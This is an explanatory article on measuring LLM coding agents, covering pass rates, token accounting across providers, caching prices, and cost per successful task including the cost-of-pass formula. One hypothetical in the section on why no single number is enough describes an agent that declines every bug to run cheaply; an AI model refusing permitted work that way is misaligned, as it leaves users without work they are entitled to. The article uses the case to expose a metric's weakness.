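# Cost per Successful Task and Token Usage as Measures of LLM Agents

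## What do pass rate, token counts and dollar costs each measure?

An LLM agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Developers usually describe an agent's performance by its pass rate (the share of its attempts that succeed), its token count (the amount of text the model reads and writes, measured in tokens), and its dollar cost. Cost per successful task combines them by dividing the total spending on all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of tasks completed. Which agent is best often depends on which of the three numbers is used, so it matters what each one measures.

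### One repair task from start to finish

The kernS function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that it crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code tried to use a variable before giving it a value. That report became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs and requests from twelve Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a well-made task.

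The agent receives the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. It might begin with the harness (the software around the model) sending the model the report, some instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, perhaps a search for "kernS", and the harness executes it and sends back the output. The model then opens the file, writes a short script to reproduce the crash, changes a few lines, runs the script again and signals that it has finished. A run can take many steps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that took 31 steps on a task from the astronomy library Astropy.

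In the experiments, the model reread the whole conversation at every step. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is a word or a piece of one, and they count everything the model reads and writes. The repair tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code.

The benchmark then applies the agent's changes and runs two sets of tests that the agent never saw. The first set fails on the old code and has to pass on the new code. For kernS, it tests that the function returns the right expression for the text that used to crash it. The second set passed on the old code and has to keep passing, so an agent can't repair kernS by breaking something else that the tests cover. The run passes only if both sets pass.

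"Agent" here means the model and harness together, as in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The harness affects the result because it supplies the tools and controls what the model reads and when the run stops. Brand and Denain cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 when a custom harness replaced the ordinary one. A pass rate therefore measures a model in a particular harness, not the model alone.

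### What each number records

The pass rate measures how often an agent's repairs pass the check, but a programmer might judge the same repairs differently. In one task from the original SWE-bench, the bug report says that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a discussion the agent can't read, so a sensible repair without that wording would fail. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks for defects like this one, and threw out 68.3% of them before assembling the Verified set.

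Brand and Denain estimated, on a deliberately strict reading, that 5 to 10% of the Verified tasks are still flawed. Yet on 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%. That is higher than expected if 5% of the tasks were unsolvable, so either the estimate was too high or some of the answers were in the models' training data. Such contamination is at least part of the explanation, since OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives it as the reason to move to another benchmark.

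A pass rate also counts every pass equally, regardless of how many tokens the run used. Among 122 passing runs that *AgentLens* (2026) classes as lucky, average token use differed by a factor of 40 between categories.

Token counts measure how much the agent used the model. They are useful for comparisons over time because they don't depend on prices, though they do depend on who does the counting. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the harnesses' pass rates were within 8 percentage points of each other, but tokens per solved task differed about fortyfold. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose harness used roughly 28,000 tokens per solved task and the OpenCode harness used 1.15 million.

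The Goose figure looks suspiciously low. With 48% of runs passing, 28,000 tokens per solved task is about 13,500 per run. Runs averaged 18 turns, which leaves about 750 tokens a turn for the instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the model's reply. Goose's token count is a single total with no breakdown, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. The two harnesses with a breakdown, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. So the harness clearly affects token use, but the evidence for a fortyfold effect is weak.

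Dollar cost measures how much the model is used, weighted by price. Providers charge different rates for text the model reads for the first time, text it reads again and text it writes, and the bill is the sum of each amount times its rate. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most published costs are estimates calculated this way from token counts. A dollar figure therefore depends on both the agent's behavior and the provider's prices on a given day. If the provider halves its prices, the figure halves even though the agent behaves the same.

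### Why no single number is enough

Suppose two hypothetical agents each attempt to fix 100 bugs. The first reads each bug report, replies that it can't help, and costs 1 cent per run. The second costs $1 per run and fixes 60 of the bugs. The first agent fixes nothing, but its cost per run is 100 times lower, and it would use fewer tokens too. The same ambiguity arises with real agents that stop early. Stopping early lowers cost per run whether the task is hopeless or solvable, so cost per run doesn't show whether the agent gave up on a bug it could have fixed.

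Pass rate alone has the opposite weakness. A developer who cares about nothing else can simply let the agent try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, a quantity known as pass@k. With an invented p of 20% and a price of $1 per attempt, ten attempts bring the success rate to 89%. They cost $10 per task if the harness always makes all ten, or about $4.50 on average if it stops at the first success. (Stopping there requires a way to recognise success. In SWE-bench the tests are hidden, so a harness that produces several repairs has to guess which one to hand in, and gains less.)

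Pass rate can keep rising with more attempts, with no obvious limit. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites the program-writing system AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from near zero with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Going from a thousand to a million attempts roughly doubled the successes. If cost grows in proportion to attempts, each success became about 500 times as expensive, but a leaderboard of pass rates would show only the doubling.

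Token totals fail in a different way, since the same total can produce very different bills. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, ran a small and a large OpenAI model on 40 tasks, three times each, with and without a "skill", which is a set of written instructions for the type of task. Three of their conditions are enough to make the point:

| Model and instructions | Pass rate | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
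|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no skill | 26.7% | 47,435 | $0.0078 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with skill | 42.5% | 47,529 | $0.0062 |
| GPT-5.5, with skill | 64.2% | 41,532 | $0.0406 |

GPT-5.5 used the fewest tokens but cost about six and a half times as much as GPT-5.4-mini with the same instructions, because its tokens cost more. GPT-5.4-mini's token totals with and without the skill were within 100 of each other, but at the same prices it cost a quarter more without the skill. Xu and Wu attribute the difference to caching, since the provider charges less for text it has already processed. Without this discount, the two conditions would have cost practically the same.

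### Comparing models, choosing an agent, setting a budget

Which numbers to report depends on what they are for, and people who measure agents have at least three different aims.

A researcher comparing how models behave wants to keep everything else constant. The SWE-bench team publishes a "Bash Only" ranking for this purpose, in which every model works in the same very simple harness. Pass rates and token counts suit such comparisons better than dollar costs, because prices also reflect things other than the model's behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues point out that prices tend to fall over time and favour developers who can serve their models at large scale. In the study by Bai and colleagues, eight models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved as on the 100 that none of them solved. This suggests that heavy token use is characteristic of certain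 models, not just a result of harder problems.

Someone choosing an agent needs results measured at today's prices, with the harness they will use, on tasks like their own. On a set of 48 repair tasks, Vals AI reported pass rates of 54.17% for Kimi K3, at $2.26 per task, and 52.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, at $4.11 per task. The pass rates differ by a single task, which is almost no evidence of a difference in ability. Kimi K3 cost 45% less but used only 28% fewer tokens, so comparing token counts would have understated the saving.

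Even a correct dollar figure misleads if the benchmark's tasks don't match the intended use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, a benchmark that gives the model all the questions about a novel together, so the model reads the book only once. Real readers would mostly ask one question at a time. Looking up only the relevant passages is about as accurate as reading the whole book. It costs half as much under the benchmark's procedure, and less than a twentieth as much when questions are asked one at a time. A buyer may also care about consistency, which an average pass rate doesn't measure. Anthropic notes that an agent with a 75% chance of passing each run will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

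A budget forecast estimates total spending, including spending on failed tasks, so the useful numbers are the cost per run, the number of runs and the spread around the average. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times per model and found a wide spread. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases token use differed by up to thirty times. These differences should mostly average out over thousands of similar tasks, but not for a single task or a small batch.

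It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks will be expensive. Of the tasks that human experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The agents' own predictions correlated with actual token use at 0.39 at best, and every model guessed too low. For two of the older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), however, describes a cheap probe that predicts the token cost of a new coding task. A cruder solution is to cap the cost of each run. The developers of the harness SWE-agent set the cap at $4, so a thousand runs would cost at most $4,000 however bad the forecast.

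### How cost entered agent evaluation

Agent benchmarks were late to report cost, probably because early agents solved too few tasks for cost per success to be useful. When *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced its 2,294 tasks, the best model solved 1.96% of them, or about 45. In July 2024, Kapoor and colleagues called for evaluations that control for cost, and asked benchmark makers to publish token counts alongside dollar figures so that readers could recalculate costs at current prices. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lets readers change the token prices on its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page and see the updated totals.

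Over the next two years, others also began to consider cost alongside performance. After GPT-5 was released in August 2025, the SWE-bench team published a post on its cost and performance, concluding that it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 and quite a bit cheaper. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting cost and delay along with the success rate, and lists retries and growing context among the hidden costs. By September 2026, the Vals AI leaderboard listed cost, tokens and time per task beside the score. The top three entries were within 0.8 percentage points of each other, or four tasks out of 500, so cost, tokens and time were more informative than the score for choosing among them.

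Research papers now often report usage or cost per success. *CarryOn* (2026), a November paper on what an agent should keep in its context, reports model calls and tokens per success, including those used on failed tasks. *FilingLoop* (2026), on agents that review and correct company disclosures, reports token totals, cost per task and cost per fulfilled requirement. It gives the last figure only where an agent fulfilled at least one requirement. Its dollar amounts are calculated from logged token use and a saved price list, and were not checked against an invoice.

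## Where do an agent's tokens go, and how do they become a bill?

Providers charge for each model call in an agent's run, at prices that depend on the type of token. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a million tokens cost between $0.30 and $15.

### Types of token and their prices

Input is everything the harness sends to the model in a call: instructions, tool descriptions, the task, and the history of earlier steps. In an agent's run, most of this text is the same as in the previous call, and the provider can avoid processing it again by caching. As a model processes input, it computes internal values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. According to OpenAI's guide to caching, the cache stores these values, not the text. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse the saved values, and the model only has to process what follows.

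Caching splits input tokens into three types. Cache writes are tokens that the model processes and the provider saves for later calls. Cache reads are tokens whose saved values the provider reuses. Uncached input consists of tokens that the model processes but the provider doesn't save.

Output consists of reasoning tokens, which the model generates before its visible answer, and visible output, which includes the commands it sends to tools. Providers usually charge the same price for both. Google once charged more for output when reasoning was on. In the forum thread *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?*, a user quotes output prices of $0.60 per million tokens with reasoning off and $3.50 with it on.

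The model's bill for a run is then

cost = U × p_in + W × p_write + R × p_read + (T + V) × p_out

where U, W and R are the numbers of uncached, cache-write and cache-read tokens, T and V are the numbers of reasoning and visible output tokens, and each p is a price per token. Some prices depend on the length of the call, in which case the sum has to be done call by call. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, costs five times as much per token once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

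Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide lists the prices for December 2026. A cache write costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price if the provider keeps the values for five minutes, and twice the ordinary price if it keeps them for an hour. A cache read costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to save text for at least 30 minutes, 2.5 times for at least 12 hours, and a tenth or a twentieth to read it again. OpenAI's discount was much smaller in 2024, when it introduced caching for GPT-4o and o1-preview at 50% off.

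Despite the surcharge for writing to the cache, caching saves money by the second call. If writes cost 1.25 times the ordinary price and reads cost 0.1 times, sending the same text twice costs 1.35 times the ordinary price of sending it once, compared with 2 times without caching. Sending it ten times costs 2.15 times that price instead of 10 times.

### Which usage fields overlap

Providers return token counts with each response, and developers calculate costs from them, but providers define the fields differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a field named `input_tokens`, but OpenAI includes cached tokens in it and Anthropic doesn't. Vertex AI's prompt count also includes cached tokens, according to Google Cloud's reference.

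| Provider | Main input field | Includes cached tokens? | Uncached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `input_tokens` | No | The field as it stands |
| OpenAI | `input_tokens` | Yes, both reads and writes | Subtract `cached_tokens` and `cache_write_tokens` |
| Google | `prompt_token_count` | Yes | Subtract `cached_content_token_count` |

OpenAI's guide gives an example of a call with 12,000 input tokens: 4,000 cache reads, 7,000 cache writes and 1,000 uncached tokens. At an input price of $1 per million tokens, with 3,000 of the writes cached for 30 minutes and 4,000 for 12 hours, the input costs $0.01515. A developer who priced all 12,000 tokens at the ordinary rate and then added the charges for cache reads and writes would get $0.02615, which is 73% too high.

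With Anthropic's fields, the likely mistake is to count too little. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks a 50-token question about a cached document of 200,000 tokens. `input_tokens` is 50, and the other 200,000 appear only under cache reads. (Anthropic's guide is not entirely consistent here. One sample response has 2,048 in `input_tokens`, which is exactly the sum of its 1,800 cache reads and 248 cache writes, as if the fields overlapped. The guide's explicit formula and its other examples all treat them as separate, so the sample is probably a slip.)

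Output fields have the same problem. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, reasoning tokens are billed as output. The usage record already includes them in the output total, so adding them again would count them twice. Google counts the model's "thoughts" separately from its answer, so leaving them out would omit the reasoning. In the forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a user asked an OpenAI model to say hello world, and the two-word reply was counted as 214 output tokens, including 192 for reasoning. The billable output is 214 tokens, and adding the reasoning again would wrongly give 406.

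Professional developers get this wrong too. Oleksiy Syvokon's code change *Fix bug with double-counting tokens in Gemini* corrected an agent program that had added Google's cached tokens to a prompt count that already included them. LiteLLM, software that sits between the agent and the provider, converts several providers' usage data to OpenAI's format, according to its *Prompt Caching* page. A developer who calls Claude through LiteLLM therefore can't assume that Anthropic's definitions still apply.

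### Why input grows with the square of the number of calls

Suppose the first call sends a prompt of P tokens, and each call adds d tokens to the history. The second call sends P + d tokens, the third P + 2d, and so on. Over n calls, the total input is

nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

Tokens from the prompt grow in proportion to the number of calls, while tokens from the history grow roughly with the square of that number, because a longer run makes more calls and sends more text in each.

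Suppose an agent has a prompt of 10,000 tokens and makes 30 calls in a run. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the context, of which the model generates 500 and the tools return 1,500. The prompt contributes 30 × 10,000 = 300,000 input tokens and the history contributes 2,000 × 30 × 29/2 = 870,000, for a total of 1.17 million. Output is only 15,000 tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the run costs $3.74.

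The model has read 68,000 different tokens, about 17 times each on average. With caching, it processes each of them once, as a cache write, and the other 1,102,000 input tokens are cache reads. At Sonnet 4.5's prices of $3.75 for writes and $0.30 for reads, the run costs $0.81. The last column gives the cost of the same token counts at Fable 5.2's prices, which are higher for everything except cache reads.

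| | Tokens | Sonnet 4.5 prices, no caching | Sonnet 4.5 prices, caching | Fable 5.2 prices, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input read for the first time | 68,000 | $0.204 | $0.255 | $0.680 |
| Input read again | 1,102,000 | $3.306 | $0.331 | $0.220 |
| Output | 15,000 | $0.225 | $0.225 | $0.600 |
| Total | 1,185,000 | $3.735 | $0.811 | $1.500 |

Caching saves 78% in this example, and measured savings can be at least as large. Across the 1,200 runs in Xu and Wu's study, the provider billed 95% of input tokens at the cached rate. Without the discount, GPT-5.4-mini with the original skill would have cost about six times as much per task.

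Caching lowers the bill, but input tokens still grow quadratically with the number of calls. If the run takes 60 calls instead of 30, input rises from 1.17 million to 4.14 million tokens. At Sonnet 4.5's prices, the bill rises from $0.81 to $2.13 with caching (2.6 times as much) and from $3.74 to $12.87 without it (3.4 times as much).

Text also costs more the earlier it enters the context. If a tool returns 2,000 tokens after the first of the 30 calls, the provider charges for one write and 28 reads, or 2.4 cents. The same result after the 29th call costs 0.75 cents, because it is only written once. If an agent opens a large, irrelevant file at the start, the provider charges for that file again in every later call.

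These savings depend on the cache not expiring between calls. Anthropic's default lifetime is five minutes, counted from the start of the call that last used the saved text. If the agent in the 30-call example runs a slow set of tests just before its last call and the cache expires, the model has to process 66,000 tokens again. This costs about 25 cents instead of 2, which adds 28% to the cost of the run. Paying for one-hour writes throughout would have added 15 cents, so the longer lifetime is worth it if even one such delay is likely late in the run.

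A change near the beginning of the prompt is just as expensive, because the provider can reuse saved values only up to the first difference. If a harness puts the current time at the top of its instructions, the provider can't reuse the saved values for anything after it. With Claude, changing a tool's definition invalidates the entire cache unless the developer uses a special mechanism for adding tools mid-conversation.

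Some harnesses keep the context short by replacing old history with a summary. If the context stays below a fixed size, total input grows in proportion to the number of calls rather than to the square of that number. Each summary causes a cache miss because it changes the text. OpenAI advises comparing the total cost before and after summarizing, because a shorter context can save money even when less of it comes from the cache.

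### Where the tokens went in 16,000 coding runs

The most detailed measurements come from Bai and colleagues' April 2026 study. They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 runs, using the OpenHands harness. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. OpenHands resends the full history, so the arithmetic of the 30-call example applies. Steady additions to a resent history make input grow quadratically, which is much slower in the long run than the "exponential" growth Bai and colleagues describe.

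Their abstract reports that agentic coding uses 1,000 times as many tokens as either code chat or code reasoning. The body gives separate figures of 1,200 times for code chat, as quoted earlier, and 3,500 times for code reasoning, where the model answers a single question about a program without using tools. The body's figures are more useful because they distinguish the two comparisons. All of these figures compare different tasks from different datasets, so they don't mean that an agent needs 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot to fix the same bug.

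Bai and colleagues divided each of Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases. Setting up took 10% of the calls, exploring the code 30%, fixing it 34%, checking the fix 17% and closing 10%. The shares of tokens would be different, because the context grows and makes later calls larger. In the 30-call example, the first 12 calls are 40% of the total but account for only 22% of the input.

Cache reads were the largest category in every phase, in tokens and in dollars. Output was relatively high only during setup, when the model did most of its planning. So most of the money went on rereading what was already in the context, even though Sonnet 4.5's output tokens cost 50 times as much as its cache reads. (Bai and colleagues put this ratio at about 80, which doesn't match the list prices of $15 and $0.30.)

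In the 31-call Astropy run, for example, the cost of cache reads rose slowly and steadily as the context grew, and the total cost per call jumped whenever new text appeared. In call 1 the main cost was output, as the model planned its approach. In call 10 it was fresh input, when the agent opened a test file, and in call 17 it was output again, when the model wrote a test script. Calls 23 and 28 were expensive because the agent ran tests and read the results. Each new piece of text also adds to the cost of later cache reads, because it joins the history and the model rereads it from then on.

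Some of the new text duplicated text already in the history, because the agents viewed the same files more than once. On the tasks that all eight models solved, around half of the file actions by Qwen3-Coder, Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 were repeats on a file they had already viewed or edited. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 viewed and edited files less often and repeated themselves less, which helps explain why GPT-5 used over 1.5 million fewer tokens per task, on average, than Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.

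The dollar amounts are less certain than the token counts. Bai and colleagues' cost formula for Claude calculates non-cached input as total input minus cache reads, then adds the cost of cache writes. If total input includes cache writes, the formula charges for them twice, once at the ordinary price and once at the write price. They report that non-cached input and cache writes "track each other closely", as they would if they were largely the same tokens. In the 30-call example, this mistake would raise the cost from $0.81 to $1.01. Cache reads would still dominate the cost, since the double charge inflates only the other costs, but the cost of calls 10, 23 and 28 might be exaggerated. Separately, the GPT-5 formula charges cache reads at a fifth of the input price, while the prices listed beside it imply a tenth.

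### Why reasoning dominates single questions

Research on single questions finds almost the opposite. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) analysed 151 pairings of a model with a benchmark, where each question took one prompt and one response. The seven benchmarks covered subjects such as competition mathematics, programming problems and graduate-level science. For models that reason before answering, the median share of total cost, input included, that went on reasoning tokens was 94.7%, and for several leading models the share was over 99%.

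Reasoning's share of the cost depended on how much reasoning the user asked for. When GPT-5.5 answered the science questions of GPQA Diamond, reasoning made up 76.7% of the cost at the "high" setting and 85.5% at "xhigh". The share was low mainly at low settings or when the final answer was long.

Both results are correct, because the two kinds of work have very different ratios of input to output. A single question, with no history to reread, might have 300 tokens of input, 5,000 of reasoning and 300 of visible answer (invented numbers). At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, reasoning is 93% of the cost. In the 30-call example, the model rereads an average of about 36,700 tokens per call and generates 500. Even if all 500 were reasoning, they would make up only 28% of the cost.

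Cache reads cost more than output if the number of tokens the model rereads per generated token exceeds the ratio of the output price to the cache-read price. On Sonnet 4.5 that ratio is 50, and the example has about 73 reread tokens per generated token, so cache reads cost more. The ratio is 100 on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and 200 on Fable 5.2, so on these models output would cost more than cache reads for the same run. The finding by Bai and colleagues is therefore partly a result of Sonnet 4.5's prices. For newer Claude models, cache reads probably dominate only in longer runs or where the model writes very little per call. At Fable 5.2's prices, input as a whole would still make up 60% of the example's bill, but mostly because of cache writes.

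Heavy reasoning can also make output most of the cost of an agent's run. If each of the 30 calls generated another 5,000 reasoning tokens, and all stayed in the context, the run would cost $4.21 instead of $0.81 at Sonnet 4.5's prices, and output would account for 59% of that.

The provider and the harness determine whether reasoning stays in the context. If it does, the user pays for it at the output price when the model generates it and at the input prices in later calls. Wani and colleagues point out that hidden reasoning doesn't necessarily lengthen the context, because the provider may drop it. Providers have been moving towards keeping it. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 discarded reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. Recent Claude models also keep earlier reasoning by default, and Anthropic counts it as input when the model rereads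 it from the cache. A single-question benchmark can't measure the cost of rereading reasoning, because it has no later calls.

### Why a token is not a fixed unit

Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so token counts from different families can't be compared directly. An unusual name, a long number or a line of indented code may take several tokens, and how many depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one model splits a source file into 10,000 tokens and another splits it into 12,500. At the same price per token, reading the file costs 25% more with the second model. The difference recurs throughout the run, because the model rereads the file in later calls.

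Bai and colleagues didn't adjust for this, so some of the gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 may come from how the two models split text. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the GPT models also opened and edited files fewer times, and those counts don't depend on the tokenizer. Tokenizer differences can distort direct comparisons of token totals and estimates that multiply one model's token count by another's price, but not cost comparisons that use each model's own token counts and prices.

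Token counts are harder to check for hidden reasoning than for visible text. A user with the right tokenizer can count the tokens in visible text and compare the total with the provider's figure, although the match isn't exact. In the hello-world reply, 22 tokens remained after reasoning, but the words account for only about four. The rest are probably the non-visible formatting tokens that OpenAI's guide mentions. Users can't make this check for hidden reasoning, because OpenAI returns the number of reasoning tokens but never their text. Google offers summaries of its models' thoughts, but the limits that users set on thinking apply to the full thoughts, so the length of a summary doesn't reveal how much the model generated.

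Usage data sometimes omits the number of thinking tokens. In a forum post titled *Batch Prediction*, a developer reports that this happened with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though the model was clearly thinking. The developer's program could no longer track its costs or stop at its budget. The same program received the correct count with Google's older Gemini 2.5 models.

Users have some indirect checks on the number of reasoning tokens they are billed for. They can set a maximum on the tokens generated in a call, and with OpenAI's models this maximum covers both reasoning and visible output, which limits the bill for a single call. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the user pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. Response times offer a rougher check. Models need time to generate tokens, so a count of 20,000 would be suspicious for a reply that took one second. But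 server load also affects speed, so a count inflated by 10 or 20% would be hard to detect this way. For now, published counts of reasoning tokens, and any costs calculated from them, rely on the provider's own figures.

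## How is cost per successful task calculated?

Cost per successful task is the spending on all runs divided by the number of tasks completed. If an agent runs once per task, this equals the average cost per run divided by the pass rate.

In an invented example, an agent attempts 50 tasks once each. It completes 30 at an average of $0.40 per run, for $12, and fails 20 at an average of $0.90 per run, for $18. The total is $30, so the cost per run is $0.60. The pass rate is 60%, and the cost per successful task is $30 divided by 30 successes, or $1.00. Averaging only the successful runs would give $0.40, which omits the $18 spent on failed runs.

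Tokens per success works the same way, with total tokens in place of total spending. It is best to calculate it separately for each type of token, because the types have different prices. At Sonnet 4.5's prices, the $30 might break down like this:

| Token type | Tokens in all 50 runs | Tokens per success | Price per million | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 2.4 million | 80,000 | $3.75 | $0.30 |
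| Cache reads | 40 million | 1,333,000 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| Output | 0.6 million | 20,000 | $15.00 | $0.30 |

If the provider halved the price of output tokens, the cost per success would fall to $0.85. Calculating this requires the three separate token counts, not just their total of 1.43 million.

If researchers run every task four times only to measure the agent more precisely, they should divide the total cost by the number of successful runs. Otherwise, the extra runs would make the agent look more expensive. If the harness normally retries after a failure, each task counts once, and the cost includes every attempt.

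### Which costs to include

Published totals are often enough to calculate cost per successful task. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) reports results for agents that look for software vulnerabilities. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the OpenCode harness solved all ten tasks for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. The EnIGMA harness solved five for $21.06, or $4.21 per success. PAgent, a method meant to save money, raised EnIGMA's total cost by 10%, to $23.22, and EnIGMA then solved three tasks instead of five, so its cost per success rose by 84%, to $7.74.

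A more expensive run can also be worthwhile if it succeeds more often. In *RegHarness* (2026), language models control a robot by writing code. Adding software that checks the robot's work during the run raised the cost per attempt by about half, from 1.51 to 2.25 yuan. The cost per success hardly changed, going from 3.83 to 3.85 yuan (a little under 60 US cents), which implies that the success rate rose from about 39% to 58%.

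The total should also include runs that crash. Vats and Golev count the tokens of runs that ended in infrastructure errors because whoever deploys the agent pays for those tokens. A run that crashes before its first model call adds no tokens, so it lowers the pass rate without changing tokens per success.

Some agents also need preparation. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, includes the tokens used to build the agent's memory beforehand in the total, then divides by the number of solved tasks. The effect on cost per success depends heavily on how much the agent is used afterwards. A hypothetical $20 of preparation adds $1 per success if the agent solves 20 tasks and 1 cent if it solves 2,000.

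*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) calculates cost only over runs that completed the task and reports the cost of failed runs separately. It argues that "what did this job cost" has no answer if the job wasn't done. This method is reasonable for describing successful runs, but it is a poor guide to what a user will pay, because users also pay for failed runs. In the same experiment, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

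### From a benchmark to a single problem

For a single problem, the corresponding question is how much it costs, on average, to keep trying until the agent solves it. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this as

cost-of-pass = C / R

where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attempts cost $1 and succeed 20% of the time, the cost-of-pass is $5.

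The formula follows from Wald's identity, a result in probability theory about adding up a random number of random quantities. If the quantities are independent and have the same distribution, the average of their sum is the average number of quantities times the average size of each. Sun, in *Wald's Identity and Geometric Expectation*, uses it to find the average number of attempts. Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. Someone who stops at the first success always ends with a total score of exactly 1, and the average score per attempt is R, so

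1 = (average number of attempts) × R

and the average number of attempts is 1/R. Applying the identity to costs instead of scores gives an average total cost of (1/R) × C.

For the identity to hold, the decision to stop can depend on the attempts made so far but not on future ones. Stopping at the first success meets this condition. Shiryaev, in *Wald identity*, adds that the average size of the quantities and their average number must both exist. The average number of attempts doesn't exist if R is zero, because the agent would keep trying forever.

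Failed and successful attempts don't have to cost the same, because C is the average over both. Let S be the average cost of a successful attempt and F that of a failed one. Then C = R × S + (1 − R) × F. Someone who retries until success pays for 1/R − 1 failures on average and then one success:

(1/R − 1) × F + S = C / R

For example, if a successful attempt costs $1, a failed attempt costs $3 and the success rate R is 50%, then the average cost per attempt C is $2 and the cost-of-pass is C/R = $4, which equals the cost of one failure plus one success.

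Dividing the cost of a *successful* attempt by R would be a mistake and would give $2 here. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones. At that ratio and a pass rate of 50%, this mistake would make the result 12% too low.

### Why a limit on retries makes no difference

In practice a harness gives up after some number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, this doesn't change the cost per solved problem. With $1 attempts that succeed 20% of the time:

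| Maximum attempts | Average spending per problem | Chance of solving it | Spending per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 20.0% | $5.00 |
| 3 | $2.44 | 48.8% | $5.00 |
| 10 | $4.46 | 89.3% | $5.00 |
| No limit | $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 |

Wald's identity also explains this. If a harness stops at the first success or after ten attempts, whichever comes first, whether it stops depends only on past results. The average spending is therefore C times the average number of attempts, and the average number of successes is R times that same number, so the ratio is C/R.

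A harness that can't recognise a success has to make all ten attempts every time. Even if someone later picks out the correct answer for free, each solved problem then costs $11.20 instead of $5. (Checks also cost money and make errors, which C/R ignores.)

### What happens when an agent repeats the same mistake?

The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went. This is plausible if every attempt starts with the original code and an empty context, but less so if the harness keeps the history of a failed attempt, because the agent may stick to a wrong diagnosis.

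Suppose each attempt costs $1. The first succeeds half the time, but after a failure each further attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. The cost-of-pass calculated from first attempts is $2. If the agent retries until it succeeds, half the problems need an average of ten more attempts, so the average cost of solving a problem is $1 + 0.5 × $10 = $6. The cost per solved problem now also depends on the retry limit. It is $2 with one attempt, $2.73 with at most two, and $6 with no limit. If the agent learned from its failures instead, and later attempts succeeded 80% of the time, the cost with no limit would be about $1.63.

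An agent can also repeat a mistake even when it starts each attempt afresh. For example, the model may misread a misleading bug report in nearly every attempt. The attempts are still independent, but R for that bug is close to zero. If R is 2%, the agent needs 50 attempts on average to fix the bug, even if its pass rate on the whole benchmark is 60%. Cost-of-pass is therefore defined for one problem, and pooling problems of unequal difficulty needs separate treatment.

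Repeated runs can reveal this behaviour. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent had a 60% chance on every task, five attempts would give a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. If it always solved the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always failed the other 40, both would be 60%. Retrying would then waste money, although the pass rate for single attempts is the same in both cases.

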